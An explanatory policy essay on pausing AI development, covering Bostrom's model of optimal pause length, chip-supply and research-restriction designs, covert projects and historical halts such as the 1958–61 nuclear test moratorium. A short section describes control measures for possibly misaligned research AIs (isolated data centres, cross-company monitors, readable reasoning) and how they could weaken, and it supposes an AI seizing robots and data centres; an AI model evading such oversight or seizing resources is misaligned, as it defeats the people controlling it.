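### Bostrom's model of when a pause helps most

Bostrom has a mathematical model of how much safety people gain by waiting at different stages. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he deliberately does not define precisely or distinguish from superintelligence. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, so they make moderate progress. Once it exists, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He therefore assumes a burst of rapid progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed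 by diminishing returns.

In the version that follows, safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by 5% a year before AGI. (This means 5% of whatever risk remains, not five percentage points.) After AGI arrives, the rate is 70% a year for 3.6 months, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on. If progress runs at a yearly rate *g* for *t* years, it multiplies the risk by

(1 − *g*)^*t*

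Researchers therefore reduce the risk by about 30% in their first 3.6 months with the finished system, and by about 48% in the first 1.3 years. At the earlier rate of 5% a year, those reductions would take about seven years and nearly thirteen years. These rates are assumed, and much of what follows depends on them.

In the model, waiting also does harm, because about one person in forty dies each year before AGI, and a successful AGI would make lives far longer and better. Bostrom weighs this harm against the gain in safety to find the best length for a pause that begins when AGI first becomes possible. He gives these results, where the initial risk is the chance of catastrophe if people launched AGI today.

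| Years until AGI | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

If the initial risk is only 1%, the model's optimal choice is not to pause in any of these cases. Many of the optimal pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because safety progress slows at those points, so further waiting is no longer worthwhile.

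This counts against pausing too early. In another version of the model, where the decision-maker can also bring AGI forward, suppose AGI would otherwise arrive in five years. If the initial risk is 20% or 50%, the best policy is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The best policy keeps all five years of preparation only if the initial risk is 80% or more. A pause can also last too long, because after 6.3 years with the finished system the risk falls by only 2% a year, and halving it again would take about 34 years.

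The short pauses depend heavily on whose interests count. The model includes only people now alive, so deaths during the wait weigh heavily, and the loss of everyone who might have lived later adds no extra weight. In a version where medicine has already made death rates very low and people care more about the distant future, the longest pause if AGI were available today rises from 6.3 years to 43. Someone mainly concerned with future generations would probably accept longer pauses too, but would have the same reason to prefer a pause after AGI exists, because research is most productive then in the model.

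The model also leaves out collapse, since it assumes that every pause ends when the decision-maker chooses and that waiting never builds up an overhang. Still, its assumptions suggest that a late pause would lose less than an early one if it were cut short. A pause that began once AGI existed and collapsed after 3.6 months would already have reduced the risk by 30%, while an early pause of the same length would have reduced it by only about 1.5%. After an early pause, a surge might also rush developers through the most productive stage of safety research so quickly that they got little benefit from it. The collapse of a late pause has its own danger, because developers could use any accumulated chips on a system that was already very capable.

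Bostrom also considers safety tests, which a riskier system is more likely to fail. With AGI five years away, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. In some other cases, tests shorten the pause because a system that keeps passing may be safe enough to launch early. He stresses that tests help only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. Good tests would still exist after a pause collapsed, but a company that feared losing a race might launch a system that had failed them.

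### What human-level AI could add

In the model, safety progress slows after about a year, even with advanced AI helping with the research. Plan A hopes for much more from the same kind of help. Astral Codex Ten estimates that billions of human-level AIs could do tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work before anyone built something stronger. At best, these AIs would replace today's kind of AI with a more mathematical kind whose alignment people could prove.

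Some early evidence suggests that AI can do useful alignment research. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude's work on ten categories of alignment failure, such as violating people's privacy. Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models on its own. In all ten categories it found a fix that improved scores on public tests without making the models less capable. But a fix can improve the score and still be narrow, as the experiments on Claude 4's bad behaviour showed. Anthropic says that measuring the success of alignment research is enormously hard, and even ten billion AIs would not help much if nobody could tell which of their answers were right.

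Plan A also may not get the burst of progress that Bostrom's model assumes. Researchers could examine human-level AI, but they most need to make superintelligence safe, and it would not exist yet. The burst would address much of the problem if the two are similar, but if superintelligence behaves very differently, even a huge number of researchers would still be preparing for a system that nobody could test.

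The AIs doing this research might not be fully aligned themselves. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan relies mainly on control, which means making it very hard for an AI to do harm even if it tries. The AIs would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything they did, and people would read their reasoning. Some of these controls would weaken if the deal collapsed before the alignment work was finished, because other countries would probably withdraw their monitors and companies would again have a reason to give up readable reasoning.

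The offset would also come late, because human-level AIs would do most of the alignment research only after the period of fastest growth in chips. If the deal collapsed at the start of 2033, the world would already have the hundredfold increase in computing power but very little of this research. By 2038 or 2039, the AIs might have done several years of research, so the offset could be much larger, although the stock of chips would be larger too.

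Alignment research would continue during a surge. The AIs that made it possible to build superintelligence in weeks could also study alignment very quickly, so losing a year would not necessarily mean losing a year's worth of research. Legislatures and inspectors would not speed up in the same way. Each company would also have to decide how many of its AIs to keep on alignment without knowing how many its rivals had moved to capabilities.

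## Pause designs that leave less to catch up with

Governments may be able to design a pause so that its collapse causes a smaller catch-up surge. Many proposals that seem to do this only make a planned ending smoother. If officials are still in charge when a pause ends, they can lift the rules slowly and avoid a jump, however large the overhang of unused chips and methods has become. In a collapse nobody is in charge, so the size of the jump depends on how much of that overhang developers already have.

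### Planned endings

The simplest way to end a cap smoothly is to raise it in steps. The cap can apply to training compute or, as in Plan A, to what AI systems can do. Researchers test the new systems after each step, before governments allow the next one.

After the three-year pause in the earlier example, the largest training runs are 125 times smaller than they would otherwise have been, and closing that gap could take years. The size that developers could reach keeps growing fivefold a year, so a cap that rises at the same rate never closes the gap. If the cap rises tenfold a year, the gap halves every year and closes after seven years, and the pause could collapse at any point before then.

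Raising the cap from the start leaves a smaller gap. If the cap doubles every year for three years, a collapse allows a jump of about 16-fold instead of 125-fold. The first run after the collapse could be just as large, but developers would already have experience with runs eight times the size of the original cap. But raising the cap also brings AI closer to the danger range during the pause.

A limit on capabilities is harder to raise in small steps, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a limit on training compute, although they would have preferred one on capabilities.

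Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, prefers a "moratorium" to a "pause". To him, a pause suggests development will resume by itself, whereas a moratorium continues until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. He has not settled on what it should limit, but the options he mentions include AI's capabilities, how fast they improve each year, and the computing power developers may use to automate AI research.

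Requiring a decision to end a pause keeps it from ending suddenly by expiring on a fixed date. It may also discourage stockpiling, since a company that knows when the rules will lapse has good reason to have chips ready that day. But a government can still repeal a moratorium, a court can strike it down and a rival can break it. Ord accepts that computing power might build up and that many developers might end up just below the limit, ready to race. If that is the worry, he says, governments could restrict the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment.

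### What four designs leave behind

Restricting equipment would shrink the stock, so it would help even if nobody had planned how the pause would end. The table compares four designs by what developers would have on the day the pause collapsed. The times are rough estimates.

| Design | What developers have on the day | Time to get far more chips | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze hardware and improve software slowly | About as many chips as at the start, with better methods already in use | 3 to 5 years for a hundredfold increase | AI that is harder to understand, and methods that may leak |
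| Ration new chips while research continues | Somewhat more chips than at the start, with much better methods already in use | Similar, or longer if factories have closed | Expensive AI, and growing danger from small clusters |
| Dismantle the chip industry | Hidden and consumer chips, plus any methods found in the meantime | 10 to 20 years, including training | Shortages of other advanced chips, and a financial crash |
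| Restrict both training and research | All the legal chips, but few new methods | Little or no wait, unless governments have also limited chip production | Loss of better AI, limits on science, and intrusive inspections |

### Freezing hardware and improving software

Forethought's alternative to Plan A is to ban new computing capacity and new chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, developers would have about as many chips as when it began. Multiplying them by a hundred would take about three years at the rate Plan A assumes, or nearly five at the recent rate reported by Epoch AI. So the extra chips that make an intelligence explosion 25 times faster in Davidson's calculation would not exist yet. The explosion might still be shorter than it would have been at the start of the deal, because some of the software progress would already have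 happened.

The main drawback is that AI may become harder to understand, because developers who can't add chips might turn to neuralese to save computing power. Forethought takes this seriously but argues that researchers will have to learn to align such systems eventually. Under a freeze, they could do this with help from weaker AI that is easier to align. If nobody ever learned to use neuralese safely, it would be a permanent algorithmic overhang.

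The essay also argues that a freeze keeps more options open. Nobody yet knows whether countries could destroy each other's data centres quickly and reliably, or whether inspectors could eliminate covert projects. Governments would learn a lot about this in the first few years of a slowdown. If they started with software and then could not tell whether neuralese models were aligned, they could add chips, though that would take a while. If they started with hardware and then found they could not detect cheating in time, they would have to destroy very valuable data centres and factories, which people would resist.

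This leaves out Kokotajlo's point that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. A software-first plan leaves the option of adding hardware later, but every software advance it allows is permanent.

Software also leaks more easily than hardware, so a covert project might keep up with legal developers at little cost. Forethought suggests better security and a preference for algorithms that work well only with a lot of computing power. Such a preference is plausible, since most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 came from methods that help more in larger runs. Developers could also design their chips and software together, so that the best software ran very inefficiently on anyone else's hardware. But these measures would do little against a government that broke the deal openly, because it would already have many of the right chips.

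### Rationing chips while research continues

In the AI Futures Project's forum discussion, someone who had worked on *AI 2040* for many months suggested relying on heavy restrictions on the chip supply. Researchers could keep looking for better algorithms, but a shortage of computing power would slow them down. The commenter thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

If the pause collapsed, developers would have few unused methods to apply, because they would have applied them as they found them, and they would have to wait for factories to make more chips. The design is more likely to fail gradually. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train AI of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁸ operations to train today would take about 7 × 10²⁰ after fifteen years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips,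 which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do that in half a day.

A chip shortage would slow this down, though. Suppose it halved the rate of improvement, roughly as happens in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model during the first twelve years of a freeze in computing power. After fifteen years, training the same system would then take about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or more than five years on sixteen H100s. So the number of years gained depends mostly on how much algorithmic progress depends on computing power, which is also the main disagreement in the dispute over how fast developers would catch up.

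### Dismantling the chip industry

Governments could also get rid of AI chips and the factories that make them, as *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes. They would have to deal with only a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan is well ahead of every other maker of advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, with lenses from the German company Zeiss. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimates that about three factories worldwide make the main processors for AI chips.

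A reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion also proposes destroying the equipment for building lithography machines and breaking up the teams that know how to use it. If the deal then collapsed, the reader expects that rebuilding the industry and training leading AI systems again would take 10 to 20 years, and governments could use that time to revive the deal. Scher and colleagues similarly say that rebuilding might take a decade or more. These are guesses, but a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four or five years even when all its suppliers are in business.

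Dismantling relies less than the other designs on governments staying committed. A new president who wanted to race could repeal a training cap immediately, but if the chips had been dismantled, there would be none to train on. But it is hard to get governments to agree to dismantling, because most of the costs come at the beginning.

The essay suggests that governments buy out the companies and pay people a mark-up for any chips they hand in. According to the essay, consumers would lose little except AI, since phones and laptops haven't improved much in recent years. That seems too optimistic, because Scher and colleagues note that some of the same manufacturing processes also produce smartphone chips, so people would need a new source even for phones no better than today's.

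The reader expects dismantling to cause a huge stock market crash, but points out that Plan A would cause one too. Investors could not be sure that Plan A's initial shutdown would be temporary, and might dislike keeping data centres in Mongolia under threat of Chinese bombing. The reader guesses that Plan A's initial crash would be 30% to 50% as large as the crash from dismantling, so industry would react fiercely to the start of either plan.

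Another commenter objected that a long delay is worth much less if people don't spend it building and using somewhat better AI. The reader answered that the world might become safer anyway, as Europe has become more democratic and peaceful since 1926. Such a change depends on the deal lasting for generations. If the deal broke early, the slow rebuilding would still give governments some years to act, but with little new AI to help them.

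Waiting also makes dismantling less effective. As chips spread and chipmaking technology improves, governments are more likely to miss some of the hardware, and better open models make whatever they miss more dangerous.

### What a covert project gains when chips are scarce

Kokotajlo said that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried about hidden chips. He thinks a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A, because legal projects would have vastly more. But if governments had destroyed nearly all the legal chips, the same project might be the most advanced in the world.

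He imagines that by 2040 the economy has recovered from dismantling, but talks on how to restart AI safely are making no progress. The covert project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030. The project is a few years from fully automating AI research, and would probably have superintelligence a few years after that.

The size of the hidden stock makes this plausible. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s would take a little over three years to train a system using 10²⁸ operations. With algorithms ten times more efficient, the same chips could train an equally capable system in about four months, and with algorithms a hundred times more efficient, in about twelve days.

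The reader was less worried, for several reasons. Countries frightened enough to blow up their own chip factories would probably not want to attempt a covert project. If one did, the reader put the chance of spies discovering it at over 70% and expected other countries to bomb it. Most of the chips might also fail after about five years, with no factories to make replacements. Even a very capable AI would have less to work with in a world with few robots or data centres, whereas under Plan A it could try to seize both.

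Another commenter pointed out that fear of AI doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. Each country could still gain power over the other by building something slightly more capable than the deal allowed. The reader replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would benefit from cheating.

Detection seems to be the strongest of the reader's arguments. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s from their size, heat and electricity use. A project with 100,000 would therefore have to spread them over many smaller sites, which would make large training runs harder. The argument that chips wear out is weaker, because customers in 2026 were still paying to rent four-year-old H100s, and a careful project could leave spare chips switched off. Kokotajlo himself said the outcome of such a contest was not obvious.

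### Restricting both training and research

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would let people keep their chips but not use them to build better AI. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Inspectors would have to approve runs above 10²², and owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s at a monitored site. The agreement would also ban research into better AI chips and research that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

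They would also restrict research, because better algorithms alone would undermine a compute cap. If training became three times more efficient each year, then after five years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, twelve times the compute used to train GPT-4. A research ban could make a big difference even if it only halved the rate of improvement, because the legal run would then match one of about 1.6 × 10²⁵, slightly less than GPT-4's.

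It would be hard to enforce, and Scher calls it one of the plan's weak points. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers, by the paper's estimate, and perhaps only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview many of them and track where they work, but would have much more trouble finding a few people testing an entirely new approach on ordinary computers.

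If the agreement collapsed, developers would have few new methods but could start using their chips at once. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training run in a little over two days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips might leave other countries too little time to stop a country that broke the rules. They accept this risk so that people can go on using today's AI, and they hope inspections and the threat of force will be enough.

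To address stockpiling, one clause allows the agreement's governing council, initially just the United States and China, to limit how many AI chips companies make each year. The limits would leave room to replace old chips and expand modestly. But they are optional, and both countries would have to agree to them. Without them, the number of chips could keep growing throughout the pause, so this clause may affect the size of a surge more than the exact level of the training cap does.

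The agreement has no end date. A country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before leaving. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other countries could sabotage or attack its facilities. These rules might work well against a small country but would probably do much less to restrain the United States or China, since either could refuse to give up its chips and the other might not risk a war to take them.

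By the paper's own account, the agreement would also mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections might expose commercial and military secrets, and governments could abuse the powers they need for enforcement.

A covert project would have no legal competitors at the frontier under this agreement either. But if other countries discovered it in time, they could restart large training runs on their own chips within days, which they could not do if they had dismantled their chip industries.

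## What past halts in technology and arms show

Overhang makes a pause harmful only if the pause ends suddenly and progress then catches up. Past halts offer some evidence on both conditions. Peacetime bans on technologies have seldom ended suddenly, and a search for surges after them found no clear case. Arms agreements have ended suddenly more often. One of them, a halt to nuclear testing, collapsed in 1961, and the busiest year of testing on record followed.

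### A search for past overhangs

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger (2023) looked for technologies that had stalled and then surged in the way people fear AI would. He looked at several hundred graphs from two sources. One was the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries and mostly tracks the cost and production of technologies. The other was a set of 21 AI Impacts case studies, which mostly track record performance.

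He looked for technologies whose graphs showed a clear upward trend, then a pause, then fast growth back to the trend. When a graph had that shape, he checked whether something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had caused the pause, and whether better inputs had caused the growth. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalized. He found no good example.

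The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned factories to more urgent work. The record rose again in 1947, but large gains came only from 1963, when jet-powered cars raised it very quickly for two years. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, and private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. The new records did not quite reach the pre-war trend, and progress soon stopped again.

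This case resembles an AI pause in that the main input kept improving while nobody could use it. But the surge came 18 years after the war ended, because record-breakers had to wait for the engines, whereas AI companies already have chips. The stakes were also low. Heninger notes that even the most expensive record cars cost no more than tens of millions of dollars, and that somebody might have tried a jet engine sooner if the technology had mattered more. AI developers would have far more money and reason to hurry.

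Fibre-optic cables match the expected shape better, since their performance stalled and then returned to its old trend. The stall happened because the next generation of cable needed three technical changes at once, while most earlier generations had needed only one. Since no law or war caused it, this case is not evidence about bans, but it does show that a technology can catch up completely after a delay.

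### Alcohol, DNA and nuclear power

Under Prohibition, the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. During those years American factories became more efficient and other countries went on producing alcohol, so American producers might have come back with much lower costs. Heninger could not find comparable prices from before and after, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. This is weak evidence, because Prohibition ended during the Great Depression, when people had less to spend.

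Research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, is a better precedent for a planned ending. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences imposed a temporary ban on these experiments, and scientists obeyed it even though the academy had no power to enforce it. The ban's supporters used the time to write strict guidelines, which replaced it at the Asilomar conference a year later and still prohibited some experiments. Regulators have since relaxed some of the rules, but the field remains more restricted than it was before 1974. An AI pause would involve rival governments and much more money, and if it collapsed there might be no rules ready to replace it.

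Nuclear power was never under a general ban, but tighter safety regulation reversed a steady fall in the cost of building American reactors in the 1960s. Advocates of looser rules hope to cut costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level. Heninger points out that nobody expects costs to return to the old trend, which would have made reactors about a million times cheaper by now.

Some readers of the LessWrong version, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, thought his examples supported the opposite conclusion. One argued that nuclear power does have an overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that companies mostly haven't built. If governments relaxed the rules, this reader expected growth to be slow while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, then faster. The cost of materials would keep prices from falling anywhere near a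 millionfold.

AI might follow that pattern after a long ban on research that had scattered the specialists. It is less likely to after a cap on training runs that lasted a few years, because companies would still have their staff and data centres.

### Why bans seldom end cleanly

Heninger suggests several reasons why he found so little. Governments pass rules more readily than they repeal them. The coalition that won a temporary ban usually still exists when the ban is due to end, and it has the advantage of defending the status quo. The industry that opposes the ban has probably lost money and influence in the meantime. Even a party that wins an election on a promise of repeal may fail to deliver it, as the Republicans did with Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law. Governments that do lift a ban often keep some of the restrictions.

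Zach Freitas-Groff studied policies that American states adopted by narrow margins in referendums. After a few decades about 40% were still in force, and the share then stayed about the same for the rest of a century. So policies can last a long time, but about 60% of these ended within a few decades. An AI pause meant to last for decades would have to outlast most of them.

A ban can also end the excitement that a new technology depends on. Investors move their money elsewhere, students choose other careers, and people already in the field start to leave. Heninger thinks money might return quickly after a ban but skilled people would take longer. He also doubts that chips would improve as fast without AI companies buying them. Other sceptics have developed this argument further.

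These reasons apply best to a domestic ban. Inertia protects a law because its opponents have to win a vote to repeal it, but any major party to a treaty can end the treaty alone. If a government left an AI treaty because it feared a rival, it would probably also supply money and staff itself, so it would not have to wait for investors to regain enthusiasm.

### How much the search can tell us

The survey is less conclusive than its several hundred graphs suggest. Most technologies have never been through a halt imposed from outside, so their graphs can't show whether progress catches up after one. The relevant cases are important technologies that the world stopped and then released, and there have been very few. Heninger discusses only a handful of possible cases, and none was a worldwide ban on a technology that rival governments badly wanted.

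In most of his cases, the main input also didn't keep improving the way chips do. A reader of AI Impacts similarly argued that many technologies improve mainly through research on the technology itself, so a ban stops the research that would have produced an overhang. AI may depend more on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper.

The search could also have missed a dangerous surge. Heninger looked mainly for growth that returned to the old trend, but a partial catch-up might be fast enough to do harm. A surge of a few months might be hard to see on a graph covering a century.

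The survey opens with a one-word answer, "No", but his conclusion is more moderate. He still considers overhang plausible, but thinks AI would more likely resume at its old pace or more slowly. The survey is a good reason not to assume that a surge always follows a ban. It is much less informative about a pause that collapses because of a rival, for which arms agreements are a better guide.

### The nuclear test moratorium

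In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that all three countries held last-minute tests in September and October. They then stopped for almost three years while they negotiated a permanent ban. The talks stalled over inspections because the United States wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors and the Soviet Union wanted a veto over such visits.

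The moratorium was voluntary and had no inspectors. It stopped tests but not the production of bombs, so both countries' stockpiles kept growing. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later.

The Soviet Union had been preparing to resume nuclear testing long before it announced that it would. Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues (2005), in *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya*, found that during the moratorium it built a large new test area on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya for bombs of around 100 megatons. (A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.) According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, in 1960 workers also began digging tunnels there for underground tests. A week after the announcement, a secret American intelligence estimate, *Implications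 of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), judged that preparations at the test sites had been under way for many months. It also judged that Soviet leaders had kept the option open and made the final decision in late July. But Premier Khrushchev had already told his scientists about the plan on 10 July, according to Wellerstein (2021), in *An unearthly spectacle*.

The test counts in the table come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The last column gives the combined yield of the atmospheric tests at Novaya Zemlya, as reported by Khalturin and colleagues.

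| Year | US tests | Soviet tests | Tests worldwide | Yield at Novaya Zemlya (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 55 | 4.5 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 116 | 16.2 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 (all French) | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 71 | 86.2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 178 | 132.7 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

If the Soviet Union had kept testing nuclear weapons at its 1958 rate, it would have carried out 136 tests from 1959 to 1962. It carried out 138, all in the last sixteen months, so by that measure it caught up completely. The United States carried out 106, about a third of the 308 it would have carried out at its 1958 rate.

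Both comparisons depend on using 1958 as the baseline, when the approaching deadline raised the number of tests. At its 1957 rate the United States would have carried out 128 tests, so 106 looks like a fairly full recovery. But testing had been growing quickly before the halt and might have kept growing without it. In that case, the Soviet Union would not have caught up to where it would have been without the halt.

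The bombs also became much bigger. Novaya Zemlya had 24 atmospheric tests in 1958 and 24 in 1961, but the average yield was about five times higher in 1961. More than half of the total yield in 1961 came from one bomb, the largest ever exploded, with estimates ranging from 50 to 63 megatons. The total yield was higher still in 1962, although no single test was as large.

### A bomb from stored parts and ideas

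The development of that largest bomb, now usually called Tsar Bomba, shows how an overhang can work. Wellerstein reports that Soviet engineers had a bomb of perhaps 20 to 30 megatons ready in the autumn of 1956, but officials postponed the test because they were unsure of its effects. The government later scrapped the bomb but kept the casing. In February 1958 two physicists showed in a test that a more efficient way to transfer energy inside a hydrogen bomb worked. In 1961 the designers used the new method and the old casing to build a bomb in about four months. Its design could have produced 100 megatons, though it was no bigger or heavier than the 1956 version.

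The moratorium had kept them from testing the idea at this scale, much as a cap on training would keep AI researchers from trying new methods in very large runs. But both the method and the casing were older than the moratorium, so some of the overhang had built up before testing was banned.

The work was rushed. Andrei Sakharov led the project, and one of his colleagues concluded that the design would fail. Sakharov disagreed but lacked the mathematical tools to prove it, and he changed the design a few days before the test. He also replaced uranium in the bomb with lead, which halved the yield and greatly reduced the fallout. In 1958 he had calculated how many people fallout would kill over thousands of years, so one piece of safety research from before the collapse did affect what the designers built. Sakharov had also argued against resuming tests, but Khrushchev angrily dismissed his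 objections.

### How the United States responded

The Americans had not prepared in the same way. According to the foreword to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle 1985), an official history, the United States had dismantled most of what it needed for testing in Nevada and the Pacific. Kennedy approved underground tests on 5 September, and they began in the middle of the month. Atmospheric tests were much harder to restart. He ordered preparations for them in November, and they began in late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet tests started. Even so, the United States carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year.

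The United States had to rebuild the equipment and teams for its largest tests. An AI company that had followed the rules might recover faster, because it would have kept its data centres running to serve customers.

In *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), the text of a March address, Kennedy said that more than half of the Soviet Union's tests the previous autumn had been aimed at developing new weapons. Fourteen had yields of about a megaton or more, nearly half of all Soviet tests of that size up to then. But he did not think the series had given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority. Its laboratories, he said, would need two or three years to use the data and another series of tests to confirm what they learned.

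So a surge in testing did not immediately lead to a surge in military power. The same might happen with AI if developers mainly learned from a huge training run how to do the next one better. But a training run can produce a working system within months, and unlike a bomb, that system can help build its successor. A surge in AI activity could therefore lead to new capabilities much faster.

Kennedy also said that American scientists had analysed the 1958 data repeatedly and could learn nothing more from it. Belrose similarly worries that alignment researchers would run out of useful experiments during a long pause. Bomb designers reached that point in less than four years, but AI researchers have more to work with because they can run new experiments on old models.

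### What the 1963 treaty changed

Kennedy told Americans that he would never again offer a nuclear test moratorium without inspections. He said that staying ready for a sudden restart would not work either, because good scientists won't concentrate on preparing an experiment that may never happen. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain instead agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections on Soviet soil, and the negotiators finished in 12 days.

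The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, but Burr and Montford argue that it helped the arms race continue by making underground tests routine. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty failed to stop the development of better bombs, but it has lasted more than sixty years, perhaps partly because weapons designers could keep working within it. For the same reason, a cap on AI training that allows much useful work might last longer than a full pause. It might also leave fewer untested methods if it failed, but it would allow more progress in the meantime.

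The United States also resolved to stay ready to resume the banned tests. *The possibility of bigger bangs* (2021) describes how Sandia, a weapons laboratory, built bomb casings with fuses and parachutes so that crews could quickly insert a nuclear device and drop it. In 1977 the Joint Chiefs of Staff were still reporting on this readiness to the Department of Defense, and judged it adequate. But the 1985 foreword to Ogle's history warned that underground testing maintained only a small part of what atmospheric tests would require.

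The Americans meant this readiness to deter the Soviet Union from cheating. Countries in an AI pause might keep chips and training plans ready for the same purpose. If the pause collapsed anyway, these preparations would make the surge faster.

### Test halts that did not end in a surge

Later halts turned out differently. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in August 1985, while the United States continued. The Soviets conducted 27 tests in 1984, none in 1986, 23 in 1987 and 16 in 1988, according to official Russian figures reproduced by the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Testing resumed at a slightly lower rate than before. This halt was shorter than the first one and ended without a crisis like the one over Berlin.

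The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in October 1990, and the United States in September 1992. Neither Russia nor the United States had tested again by October 2025, when the Arms Control Association last reviewed its list. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never come into force, so this informal halt has lasted over thirty years without the legal protection its supporters wanted.

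These cases suggest that the length of a halt is a poor guide to what happens when it ends. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, it had prepared in secret, its designers had ideas they badly wanted to test, and its leader wanted to look strong in a crisis. An AI pause could easily collapse under similar conditions, especially if chips had kept improving.

### Battleships and aircraft carriers

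The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 almost stopped the main naval powers from building new battleships. Governments soon found ways around its limits. A reader of Heninger's survey pointed out that the United States got more performance out of each ton, Britain used a loophole, and Italy understated the weight of its ships. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

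Everyone therefore had two years' warning. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could, but the first of them took almost four years to finish. The fixed end date let the British prepare, but they still couldn't expand their fleet quickly.

The reader argued that a surge did come in the Second World War, when the United States built 141 aircraft carriers but only ten battleships. If each small escort carrier counts as 30% of a full-sized one, the country built more than eight times the carrier strength it had at the start of the war. Aircraft had kept improving while the treaty held back shipbuilding, much as chips might keep improving during an AI pause. The reader also suggested that Japan would not have attacked if the United States had built carriers steadily, because Japan would have seen how much the Americans could produce.

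Another reader replied that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and would have done so in any war with Japan. Without the treaties or the war, this reader argued, it would not have had more than thirty full-sized carriers in 1945. The reader also doubted that carriers were a good measure of naval strength, since carrier aircraft sank only two battleships at sea, and each sinking took many planes.

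Heninger then looked at figures for the total tonnage of several navies, which seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for none of the other great powers. A naval historian convinced him that the figures were unreliable, and in places wrong by a factor of about ten. He also thought that the size of a navy depends mostly on how threatened a country feels.

War explains the number of ships better than a construction backlog does. The treaty expired five years before the United States entered the war, so a backlog can't account for most of the shipbuilding that followed. Better aircraft help explain why the country chose carriers and why each one was so useful.

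The two causes might be just as hard to separate after an AI pause. A government that abandoned a pause because of a rival would probably increase spending at once, and years of chip improvements would let that money buy more computing power. Some of the surge would have happened in a crisis even without a pause, but the surge would still leave little time for safety work.

### How much warning agreements give

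The test moratorium ended with two days' notice, and the naval treaty ended with two years' notice. Two more recent agreements also ended very differently from each other.

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In 2021 the two countries extended it to February 2026, so they knew the end date five years ahead. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which ended the exchange of data, though it said it would keep to the limits. The treaty then went three years without normal checks and expired with no successor.

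The 2015 Iran nuclear deal ended more abruptly. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, but a new US president who disliked the deal withdrew from it in May 2018. Iran waited about a year, then began to exceed the limits in stages.

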